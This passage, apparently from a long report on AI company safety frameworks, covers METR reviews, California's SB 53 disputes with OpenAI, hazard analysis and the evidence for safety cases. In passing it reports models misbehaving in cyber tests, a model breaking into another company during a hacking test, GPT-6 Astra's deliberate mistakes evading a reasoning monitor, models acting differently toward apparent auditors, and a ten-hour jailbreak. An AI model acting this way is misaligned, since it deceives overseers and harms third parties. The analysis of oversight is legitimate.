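Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the first under its new policy, covered more than sabotage. One section rated the risk from models automating research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, though it did not claim that the risk was high. METR had endorsed the conclusions of both sabotage reports, so this verdict was much harsher.

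METR has also begun to write its own assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An outside author can choose which questions to ask, while a reviewer mostly responds to an argument the company has framed.

Anthropic's newest risk report, published on 14 August 2026, runs to 186 pages and covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), none of the ratings is above "low". Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models now score too high on its best tests for the results to be informative. In a later system card, Anthropic wrote that its model remained well below its human researchers.

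The misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low", which Anthropic attributed to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The change is encouraging, since a company that wanted only reassurance could have explained the incidents away. The incidents also lend support to METR's suspicion of undetected misbehaviour. But without numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the risk rose by half or tenfold.

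The report also disclosed a safeguard failure. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on about 133 million conversations with the company's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer could have agreed with every step of an argument that relied on those classifiers and still been wrong, because one of its premises was false.

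Training pressure on written reasoning evidently also remained a problem after METR's question about Opus 4. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists among the report's disclosures that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to grading "quite a lot".

### What safety engineers would add

Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers leave out much of established safety-case practice. If they are right, the method's record in nuclear power and aviation gives no reason to expect the researchers' version to work. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which people write a document to confirm a decision they have already made.

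Starting the argument at the design stage, as they want, might lead developers to change the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, for example, or to weigh the danger before building a new design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read. The episode with METR's checklist supports starting early. Anthropic wanted to use Opus 4's written reasoning as evidence, but its own training may already have spoiled that evidence. If somebody had written "we will need to trust the reasoning" at the start, the trainers would have had a reason to avoid affecting it.

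The critique is less convincing about how much work a safety case takes. Anthropic needed six months for a report that covered only sabotage and began after training, and it now has to publish a risk report every three to six months. A full safety case for every model, from design to retirement, would take far more work. Companies could keep one argument and update it for each model, but METR warned that even Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed too much for much of the reassurance about one to apply to the other.

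Safety engineers also look for hazards more systematically. Bowman's team arrived at its nine pathways by arguing about the list until it seemed representative, and an overlooked pathway would have no argument against it. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried out an alternative that engineers already use in aviation, rail and other industries. STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, has four stages:

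1. List the losses that people want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a map of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback they receive.
3. For every control action, ask whether it could cause a hazard by being absent, wrong, badly timed or the wrong length.
4. Work out what could bring about each unsafe action.

Mylius applied STPA to an existing sketch of a safety case in which an AI agent that nobody fully trusts works with confidential code at an imaginary company. One control action is for staff to shut the agent down after it tries to send code outside the company. In the third stage, the analyst considers whether staff might do this too late. In the fourth, the analyst looks for the reasons, which may involve people and procedures as much as the model. Bowman's team spent months asking similar questions, but STPA supplies a checklist,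 so nobody has to remember to ask them.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that looser methods may miss. His trial is only modest evidence for this, since it used a fictional company and traced only four unsafe actions to their causes. He cites better evidence from a Google pilot on the reliability of ordinary online services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and catching these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

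The contractor conversations at Anthropic are a clear example of an absent control action. Anyone applying STPA to the classifiers would have had to ask what happens when they don't run, but someone would also have had to check where the classifiers were running to find the gap.

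## Checks by watchdogs and researchers once the frameworks became law

For more than two years, frontier safety frameworks were promises that companies could reinterpret, postpone or drop. An outsider who noticed a lapse could do little except complain. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) changed that when it took effect at the start of 2026. Companies still write their own frameworks, but the state can now seek fines if they break them, and the first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks of the law taking effect.

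### What SB 53 requires

The full text of California's SB 53 is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's strictest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, including their danger thresholds, their safeguards, their use of outside testers and the risks from using their models internally. The law doesn't specify the thresholds or how strong the safeguards must be. A company can change its framework but must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

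The law also limits the excuses that companies gave in 2025 for late or missing system cards. A developer must publish a transparency report, or a system card with the same required contents, no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. The amount of computation used in training now determines whether a model counts as "frontier". "Deploy" means making the model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company would struggle to fit an "experimental" release to the general public into that exception. But companies often keep their training computation secret, so outsiders can't always tell whether a model is above the threshold.

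Only the state's Attorney General can sue under these rules, for at most $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company subject to the strictest duties. Bad publicity and a state investigation are probably bigger deterrents than the fines.

SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance. It makes an exception for statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. It makes no such exception for failing to follow the framework itself, so a company that honestly misreads its own rules could still be breaking the law.

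### GPT-5.3-Codex and three disputed words

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had released the model without safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

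The disputed rule is in a table that lists risks and safeguards for each danger level. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and lists no other condition. In the risks column, however, OpenAI explains that a model's ability to bypass its controls, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could leave the company unable to track all other risks. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

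Midas read the safeguards column literally. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions.

OpenAI's reading has some basis. The safeguards are supposed to be specific to the risks listed beside them, and the only risk in that row involving a misaligned model depends on autonomy. If the model isn't autonomous enough to cause that harm, protections against it would achieve little.

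But other parts of the framework fit Midas's reading better. The safeguards column already has conditions, such as "for external deployment", so the drafters could easily have added one about autonomy. A second table calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any tracked category, although the column heading describes this as a "potential response". A third table lists a lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI could argue that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, but had to do so in a safeguards report for its Safety Advisory Group to assess.

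OpenAI would have found that report hard to write. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It monitored its staff's use of the model, but not in real time, and conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

OpenAI's reading is also hard to reconcile with its own cybersecurity rating of GPT-5.3-Codex. A model counts as High for cybersecurity if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. OpenAI rated the model High because it couldn't rule out either ability. Yet automating a whole operation is very close to the framework's definition of long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI treated this doubt as enough reason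 to protect against criminals, but not against the model itself.

The test results didn't settle whether the model was autonomous. The security company Irregular, which supports OpenAI, tested it on multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of the challenges. But American government testers saw it still making new discoveries after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that its results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

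These documents don't show how OpenAI's staff understood the rule before the release. If an internal memo from 2025 applied the autonomy condition, the company had just worded its rule badly. But if nobody had mentioned the condition until a model triggered the rule, the company reinterpreted the rule in a way that suited it.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The critics had a history with OpenAI. Encode had worked on SB 53, and Fortune (2025) had reported Calvin's accusation that OpenAI used intimidation tactics against the group. Tyler Johnston, the founder of Midas, had added his own thread to that discussion. They may have been inclined to read OpenAI's wording unkindly, but anyone can check the tables. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

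### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its official framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it. The new document covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It defines three tiers of ability for each risk except manipulation.

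In September, Midas made its second complaint, alleging at least three violations of SB 53, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself and then GPT-6 Astra, with system cards that gave no tier in any category. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

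Johnston argued that a company may choose its own rules but then has to follow them. That is a fair summary of SB 53, but the missing labels alone are not an obvious breach, because OpenAI didn't clearly promise to publish a tier for every model. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes details of its assessments when a model launches.

It is more useful to check whether the transparency report is missing information. SB 53 requires the report to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments that the company carried out under its framework, and their results. For Astra, a reader can fill in some of the tiers from what OpenAI published under the older framework.

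| Category | Tiers defined | What a reader can infer about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | Tier 3, whose definition almost matches the Critical level |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three | Below Tier 3 for biology, because OpenAI rated the model below Critical |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No tier to assign |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | Only part of the answer |

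The complaint is mainly about labels in the first two categories, but it is much stronger for loss of control. A model reaches Tier 2 if it performs complex, sustained tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Astra may well meet the evasion condition, since OpenAI's monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate mistakes. OpenAI didn't rate the model against the rest of the definition.

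OpenAI also wrote in the new framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it did this for Astra, SB 53 required a summary. Otherwise, OpenAI needs to explain why an estimate wasn't appropriate or practicable for a model whose hacking ability it had just rated Critical. OpenAI's simplest defence would be to point to a published assessment.

The case also shows that the law gives companies a perverse incentive to add phrases such as "where appropriate and practicable", because precise promises are easier to break than vague ones. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the new framework, and its lawyers have a professional reason to ask for more such phrases.

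### California's response

Attorney General Rob Bonta has acted against OpenAI, but his announced steps have focused on other matters. In August he opened a formal investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September and said the department was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California's laws. Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) reports that he was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

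*California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. The suit is only a few weeks old. Investigators with a subpoena can obtain internal messages and drafts that Midas will never see, and these might reveal what OpenAI's staff thought their rules meant. But a court could decide whether OpenAI is a public nuisance without interpreting the phrase "in conjunction with".

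The break-in also exposed a weakness in SB 53. Developers have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but three of the law's four definitions of the term require that somebody was hurt or that a catastrophic risk actually caused harm. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and doesn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. If a model broke into another company's systems during a hacking test and nobody got hurt, the incident could fall outside all four definitions.

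OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted amendments that would "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had good reason to seem cooperative while under investigation, but it would also have to follow the tougher rules.

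Much now depends on how California implements SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven colleagues, describes the law as a system in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the government verifies their claims. It recommends that California strengthen its supply of evaluators, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. New York and Illinois have already adopted similar laws, so others may copy California's early choices.

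One of those choices is how much detail to require in the frameworks. Midas could make its February complaint only because OpenAI had written down a specific safeguard. If the state requires little detail, it will be almost impossible to catch companies violating vague frameworks.

The Carnegie report doesn't test whether any company complied. It also shows how small the pool of experts is. Since working on it, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues disclose these moves. The moves don't prove bias, but the people checking the companies may often be former or future colleagues of the people who work there.

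### Do companies act on outside findings?

A company can follow its framework and still ignore the faults that outsiders find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), a Belfer Center paper by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, looked for evidence of this in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers extracted 1,120 distinct findings from the reports.

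They judged that 211 of these were adverse test results that might reveal a credible hazard by the standards of the companies' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. The team then searched for a specific and proportionate public response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company explicitly linked it to the finding. The team found no such response for 154 of the 179 results, or 86%.

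The share of serious warnings that companies ignored may be lower than 86%, because a company that quietly fixed a fault would count as having done nothing. There are sometimes good security reasons to stay quiet, and what counts as "proportionate" is a matter of judgement. But the public can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, which is worrying in itself.

In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI reported that testers from the UK AI Security Institute built a jailbreak in about ten hours that succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden hacking requests, given up to 200 attempts per request. OpenAI may have fixed the jailbreak soon afterward, but its account of the test doesn't mention a fix.

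Governments also rarely acted. The Belfer Center team found some sign that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Scoring companies on whether they follow their own frameworks would be harder than scoring their transparency. Stanford's transparency researchers can ask every company the same 100 questions, but under SB 53 each company writes the commitments it is judged on. A company that made five easy promises and kept them all would score 100%, while one that made 50 demanding promises and kept 45 would score 90%, even if it was much safer. A fair score would have to reflect how demanding the promises are as well as whether the company kept them. It would also have to leave out promises that outsiders can't check, which may be the most important.

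### Two disputes over access

In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's government testers, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). People in Britain feared that only the US government would review the most advanced models. Concern was also growing about how little the Trump administration had disclosed about its own AI security framework.

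In Anthropic's defence, SB 53 doesn't require companies to use any particular tester. A company must describe its approach to outside testing and report how far outsiders were involved, but it can comply while turning the British testers away. How much the decision matters depends on Anthropic's reasons and on who else tested the model. If American officials ran equivalent tests, the public mainly lost a second opinion, though the ten-hour jailbreak of OpenAI's model showed that second opinions are valuable.

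The other dispute was over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", which it announced on 9 October 2026. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The three also feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

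Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the messages, the exact policies, and how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things.

SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but it may not protect those who report them only to outside evaluators such as METR. The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, federal authorities, their own managers or certain colleagues with the power to investigate. Outside evaluators aren't on that list, although other laws may protect employees who talk to them. If a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and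 convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons.

Outside reviewers depend on employees who feel free to answer their questions. METR, for example, made its best discovery about Claude Opus 4 by asking Anthropic's staff for details.

### What outsiders can check

The disputes of 2026 give a fairly clear idea of how far public documents can take an investigator.

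| Question | What public text can establish | What needs inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company publish its framework and reports? | Almost everything | Whether an unreported model or change should have had a document |
| Did it disclose the assessments it described? | Which ones are missing from the published documents | Whether staff carried out the missing ones |
| What does an ambiguous rule mean? | Which reading fits the text better | What the drafters intended and how staff had applied it |
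| Were the safeguards working? | What the company claims | System records and independent tests |
| Why did it dismiss a researcher or refuse a tester? | The competing accounts | Internal messages and earlier decisions |

SB 53 also lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator with legal powers could therefore check later whether a redaction hid something embarrassing.

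On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators more access by having them work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Krywko (2026) collected objections in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thought the right to redact was too large a concession. He also argued that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But auditors who work beside the staff and drink with them on Fridays may find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor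 of law, called the proposal "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

These objections conflict, because the conversations that auditors need might also make them too friendly. Rotating auditors regularly might help, but Chiodo also wants an audit team to have an expert for every role on the development team, and there may not be enough qualified people to rotate.

Models may also behave differently with auditors. In August, the research group Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. Their answers to employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user. An auditor with a company badge and account might therefore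 see slightly more careful behaviour than customers do.

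## How to weigh a report of a first use

Most people can judge an AI company's safety work only from published accounts, usually written by someone who wanted the framework to succeed. These accounts still have some value, but some parts of them deserve much more trust than others.

### Reasons for doubt

Many people who report a first use designed the method themselves or had help from those who did. Designers already know what their written instructions leave out, so they may not notice that it is missing. Even SMIRK's engineers, who had not designed AMLAS, attended a workshop given by its designers.

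Readers also see only finished attempts. Suppose 20 teams try a method, 15 give up and five publish. The literature then contains five successes and no failures, although the method worked for only one team in four. Nobody knows how many teams have started on AMLAS and stopped, because a team that abandons a safety case has little to publish and no reason to announce it.

A typical report covers one project and has no comparison case. For example, Anthropic's staff found a file-permissions problem during six months of work on their first sabotage report. Ordinary security reviewers might have found it in a week or missed it entirely.

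Early users are also unusual. People who volunteer to try a safety method tend to care about safety already, so they would probably do fairly careful work with any method. A company that adopts the same method because a law requires it may do much worse.

Companies also have a lot to gain from a favorable account, which can win customers, calm regulators and help sell shares. The company usually decides what to publish and when, and it may hold a veto over an outside review, as Anthropic did over METR's.

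Nearly all of these biases make frameworks look better than they are. Because the errors mostly lean the same way, a reader can't expect them to cancel out across many reports.

### Reasons to keep reading

A single project can disprove a general claim about a method, though it can't show that the method works in general. If a method is supposed to lead any competent team from a hazard to a justified test target, one competent team that can't get there refutes that claim. SMIRK's borrowed 93% figure comes close to refuting it for AMLAS. A defender could reply that the team applied the method badly, so the refutation is only as strong as the evidence that the team was competent.

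The biases strengthen this kind of finding. SMIRK's engineers had the designers' help, plenty of enthusiasm and an easy simulated road, and they still got stuck. A busy company without these advantages will probably get stuck too.

Admissions are also more believable than boasts if they hurt the company making them. Anthropic's admission that tests had finished three days late did the company almost no harm, and a company might volunteer a small fault to seem honest about larger ones. Its admission that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques was more damaging, because it invited people to ask whether the models were more dangerous than the scores suggested.

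A frank report of a first use can expose mistakes in a safety process before they cause an accident. Outsiders otherwise usually learn of such mistakes only after an accident and a public inquiry. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, and *Ethical Assurance* (2021) mentions the crash as an example that sceptics of safety cases can cite. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

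### Do assurance cases work?

Safety cases are decades older than the AI companies' frameworks, but whether they work is still unsettled. NASA funded one of the most thorough attempts to find out. In *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), Rinehart, Rowanhill and Knight reported on a year-long investigation in which they surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. Their earlier report, *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (2015), described twelve uses of assurance cases from a range of fields.

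They presented the evidence for and against each of seven claimed benefits. Mark Winstead, an engineer at the research organisation MITRE, summarised their conclusions in *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security* (2025).

| Claim about assurance cases | Verdict, according to Winstead |
|---|---|
| They succeed where they are suitable | Well founded, on history and expert consensus |
| They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone | Easy to substantiate |
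| They allocate responsibility better | Appears well backed |
| They organise information better | True, but the necessary rigour can make them less accessible |
| They cope with modern certification problems | Largely well supported, especially for complex or new technology |
| They offer an efficient route to certification | Maybe, once an organisation has experience |
| They are a practical way to establish due diligence | Appears well founded |

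This endorsement is weaker than it looks. The first claim is almost impossible to refute, because after any failure somebody can say that the project wasn't suitable. The other six concern thoroughness, responsibility, information and certification, which are worth having but are not the same as a reduction in accidents.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". They note that the NASA-funded study relied entirely on existing literature, which contained very little systematic research, and on what interviewees said about their own work. They describe published accounts of big, successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Their assessment is more credible because all three work at the University of York, where AMLAS was developed, and had good reason to prefer a more favorable conclusion.

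Their criticism matters for AI because Buhl and colleagues cite the same study when they say that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. Some of AI researchers' confidence in the method therefore rests on fewer than a dozen interviews and a mostly unsystematic literature.

Other interview studies have the same limits. The nine practitioners and experts interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) generally found assurance cases helpful for communicating safety arguments and managing safety issues. People who write safety cases can judge whether the work helps them talk to colleagues, but they can't observe whether it has prevented an accident. Researchers have developed many ways to assess confidence in a finished case, but Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) found that little is known about whether practitioners use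 them.

It would be very hard to test properly whether safety cases reduce accidents. Suppose one system in 50 has a serious accident within five years, and a safety case halves the risk to one in 100. Researchers would need about 2,300 systems with safety cases and 2,300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The safety cases would also need to be similar, but *Ethical Assurance* notes that the process varies widely between industries.

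Habli and colleagues suggest a more modest study of aircraft software, comparing a structured safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the usual certification documents. The researchers would first check whether engineers better understood how software failures lead to hazards, then count safety events over five years. One plausible result is that a more rigorous argument makes little difference to ordinary wheel-braking software but helps a lot with software that taxis an aircraft by itself. If so, a record of success or failure with familiar machines would be weak evidence about AI.

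Habli and colleagues doubt that industry would pay for such a study. They think careful observation of real companies is more practical and sometimes more revealing.

### What counts as a case study

Many papers that call themselves case studies didn't observe a real company. Wohlin (2021), in *Case Study Research in Software Engineering*, examined 100 recent articles that used the label, drawn from seven journals, and judged that only 53 were case studies. Another 46 had no real-life context, typically because the researchers had tried out an idea on a small scale in a laboratory or analysed old data from a public repository. In the remaining one, the researcher had taken part in the work under study. Wohlin classified all 100 alone in less than a week, so a second reader might reclassify a few, but probably not enough to make the label reliable.

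Wohlin proposed a stricter definition of a case study, which requires investigators to use several methods of collecting data, study something current in its real-life context, and take no active role in it. Very few reports of first uses of AI safety frameworks would meet it.

- SMIRK fails because the road was simulated and the authors built the car.
- Zeller's toy car fails too, despite the words "industrial case study" in the subtitle.
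- Hauer worked with a real company, but he led the process that he was studying.
- Anthropic's staff took an active role in everything that they reported about their own policy.

METR's reviews of the sabotage reports come closest to outside observation, since METR drew on several kinds of evidence. But its questions also led Anthropic to revise the reports, so METR was not only an observer.

A study that doesn't meet this definition can still be useful. METR's was useful because it interfered. The label "case study" still matters, because readers will assume a case study shows how people behave when nobody has arranged the situation. Habli and colleagues want researchers to state whether they worked in a natural industrial setting or only illustrated a method. They write that an illustration has "explanatory value, but no external validity", meaning it can help people understand the method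 but gives no grounds for expecting the same result elsewhere.

### How surgeons handle a first operation

Surgeons have faced a similar problem for much longer. A surgeon tries a new operation on a few patients, adjusts it along the way and, if it goes well, writes it up. In 2009, *No surgical innovation without evaluation* (McCulloch, Altman and colleagues) proposed a more orderly path called IDEAL, for Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. The table's stages follow the description in *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation* (Richards, Cousins and colleagues, 2024). The last column roughly translates each stage to safety frameworks.

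| Stage | Surgery | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Studies before any human patient | Illustrations and simulated worked examples |
| 1, Idea | The first patients | The first live use |
| 2a, Development | Surgeons keep modifying the technique | One company revises its framework while using it |
| 2b, Exploration | Several centres use a more settled technique | Other companies use the same framework |
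| 3, Assessment | A comparison with standard treatment, typically randomised | A comparison with teams that don't use it |
| 4, Long-term study | Registries track patients for years | Incident records over many years |

On this scale, Anthropic's scaling policy is at stage 2a. Other companies have their own frameworks, but these differ too much from Anthropic's to count as repetitions of it.

IDEAL's disclosure rules may be its most useful part for AI. According to *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation of surgical innovations*, surgeons should tell their hospital before they try a new procedure and report every attempt, including the failures, ideally in a free online register. Before stage 2a, they should also register a plan stating which outcomes they will measure. If a surgeon registers ten procedures and publishes papers on two, anyone can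 ask what happened to the other eight. Nobody appears to keep such a register for attempts to apply AI safety frameworks.

Surgeons haven't followed IDEAL closely. Richards and colleagues examined 48 studies in which researchers said they were using it. Of these, 41 took place at a single centre and 36 were case series, which simply describe what happened to a group of patients. Twelve reported no ethical approval, and another five said it hadn't been needed or obtained. The researchers chose their own IDEAL stage, and none defined words such as "new" or "innovation". Some described the same procedure as both new and established.

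IDEAL, a framework for first uses, had mixed results when it was first used. Only three of the 48 papers reported that surgeons had abandoned the procedure, which seems low for operations that were often entirely new. Richards and colleagues warn that researchers and journals tend to favour positive results.

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets a more specific standard for AI that advises doctors. Its checklist, DECIDE-AI, draws on the advice of 151 experts from 18 countries. It covers the period when a system's advice first affects real patients, after tests on old data but before any large trial. The AI Clinician hasn't reached this point, because no patient has received its doses.

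The checklist has 27 items, and the first would help readers of AI safety papers. As *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces it, researchers must identify the work in the title as an early clinical evaluation. They must also describe the intended users and how the system will fit into patients' care. Vasey and colleagues stress safety and human factors, such as how easily doctors can use the system, and they want researchers to account for changes between versions. A report on a scaling policy needs to account for such changes too, since a company may have tested one version of a model under one version of its policy and released a different version of the model under the next version of the policy.

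After the first round of voting, the experts dropped two of the 54 initial items, both about costs, which many of them considered a separate matter. AI companies can't treat costs separately, because a safety rule that has never cost the company anything hasn't been tested much.

### Drift or learning?

Habli and colleagues recommend comparing rival explanations of what a safety case does, including unflattering ones. They see little point in testing whether it has any effect at all, because it certainly uses money that could have paid for other safety work.

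Companies may have adopted safety frameworks because outsiders expected them to. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal rules for this reason, since having the rules brings trust and money whether or not they help with the work. When a rule gets in the way of the work, the organisation often keeps it on paper while staff carry on as before, and avoids close inspection that would expose the difference. This can happen without anyone lying, because people mostly assume in good faith that their colleagues are following the rules.

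On this account, a frontier safety framework exists mainly to reassure people, and the company will reinterpret or rewrite it whenever following it could delay or block a release.

The rival explanation is that the companies are learning. People who write a rule before anyone has tried it will get some things wrong, and a conscientious company will correct the mistakes. Surgeons are expected to keep modifying a technique at stage 2a of IDEAL, and nobody accuses them of bad faith for doing so. The nine versions of Anthropic's policy in under three years fit either explanation. Such frequent revision suggests that the company isn't ignoring its policy, but it could be making the changes to escape it.

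A company that loosens a rule just before the rule becomes expensive may be avoiding the expense, or it may have found a flaw in the rule. Timing can't settle which by itself, because people often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to apply it, and that is also when it starts to cost money. Other evidence separates the two explanations better.

| What to look at | If rules have drifted from the work | If the company is learning |
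|---|---|---|
| Direction of changes | Nearly all make compliance easier | Some make it harder or more expensive |
| Daily work | Staff do the same things before and after | Staff do something different, and records show it |
| Replacements for dropped rules | Nobody checks whether they work | The company tests them against the original purpose |
| Inspection | The company keeps outsiders away from the details | The company lets critics in and publishes what they find |

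The public evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic narrowed its definition of an insider eight days before a release that depended on that definition, which fits drift. It later gave its oversight trust the power to request outside reviews, which fits learning. Both explanations could be true of the same company, since staff might work with the rules on jailbreaks every day while the rules on pausing have not been put into practice.

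Old internal messages would help most. If staff had complained for a year that a requirement made no sense, a late change would look much more innocent. A company could also provide evidence without opening its archives. Before a round of tests, it could list publicly which results would lead it to tighten a rule, and afterwards report which of them it had found.

### How far a report should change your mind

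A reassuring report is weaker evidence than a decision that required a sacrifice, and a simple calculation shows by how much. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose 200 AI companies have safety frameworks, but the frameworks change costly decisions at only 100 of them. A company picked at random then has a 50% chance of having a framework that changes such decisions.

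Suppose the company publishes a favourable report about its own framework. Perhaps 90 of the 100 companies with effective frameworks would do this, but so would 80 of the 100 without, because a good report is useful to them too. Of those 170 reports, 90 come from companies with effective frameworks, so the chance that this company's framework is effective rises from 50% to 53%.

Suppose instead that outsiders can document a costly delay that the company attributed to its framework. Perhaps 50 of the companies with effective frameworks would have such a delay on record, since not all of them will have had a reason to delay, compared with 10 of the others. The chance that a company with a documented delay has an effective framework then rises to 50 in 60, or 83%.

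| Evidence | Likelihood if the framework matters | Likelihood if it doesn't | Resulting chance that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
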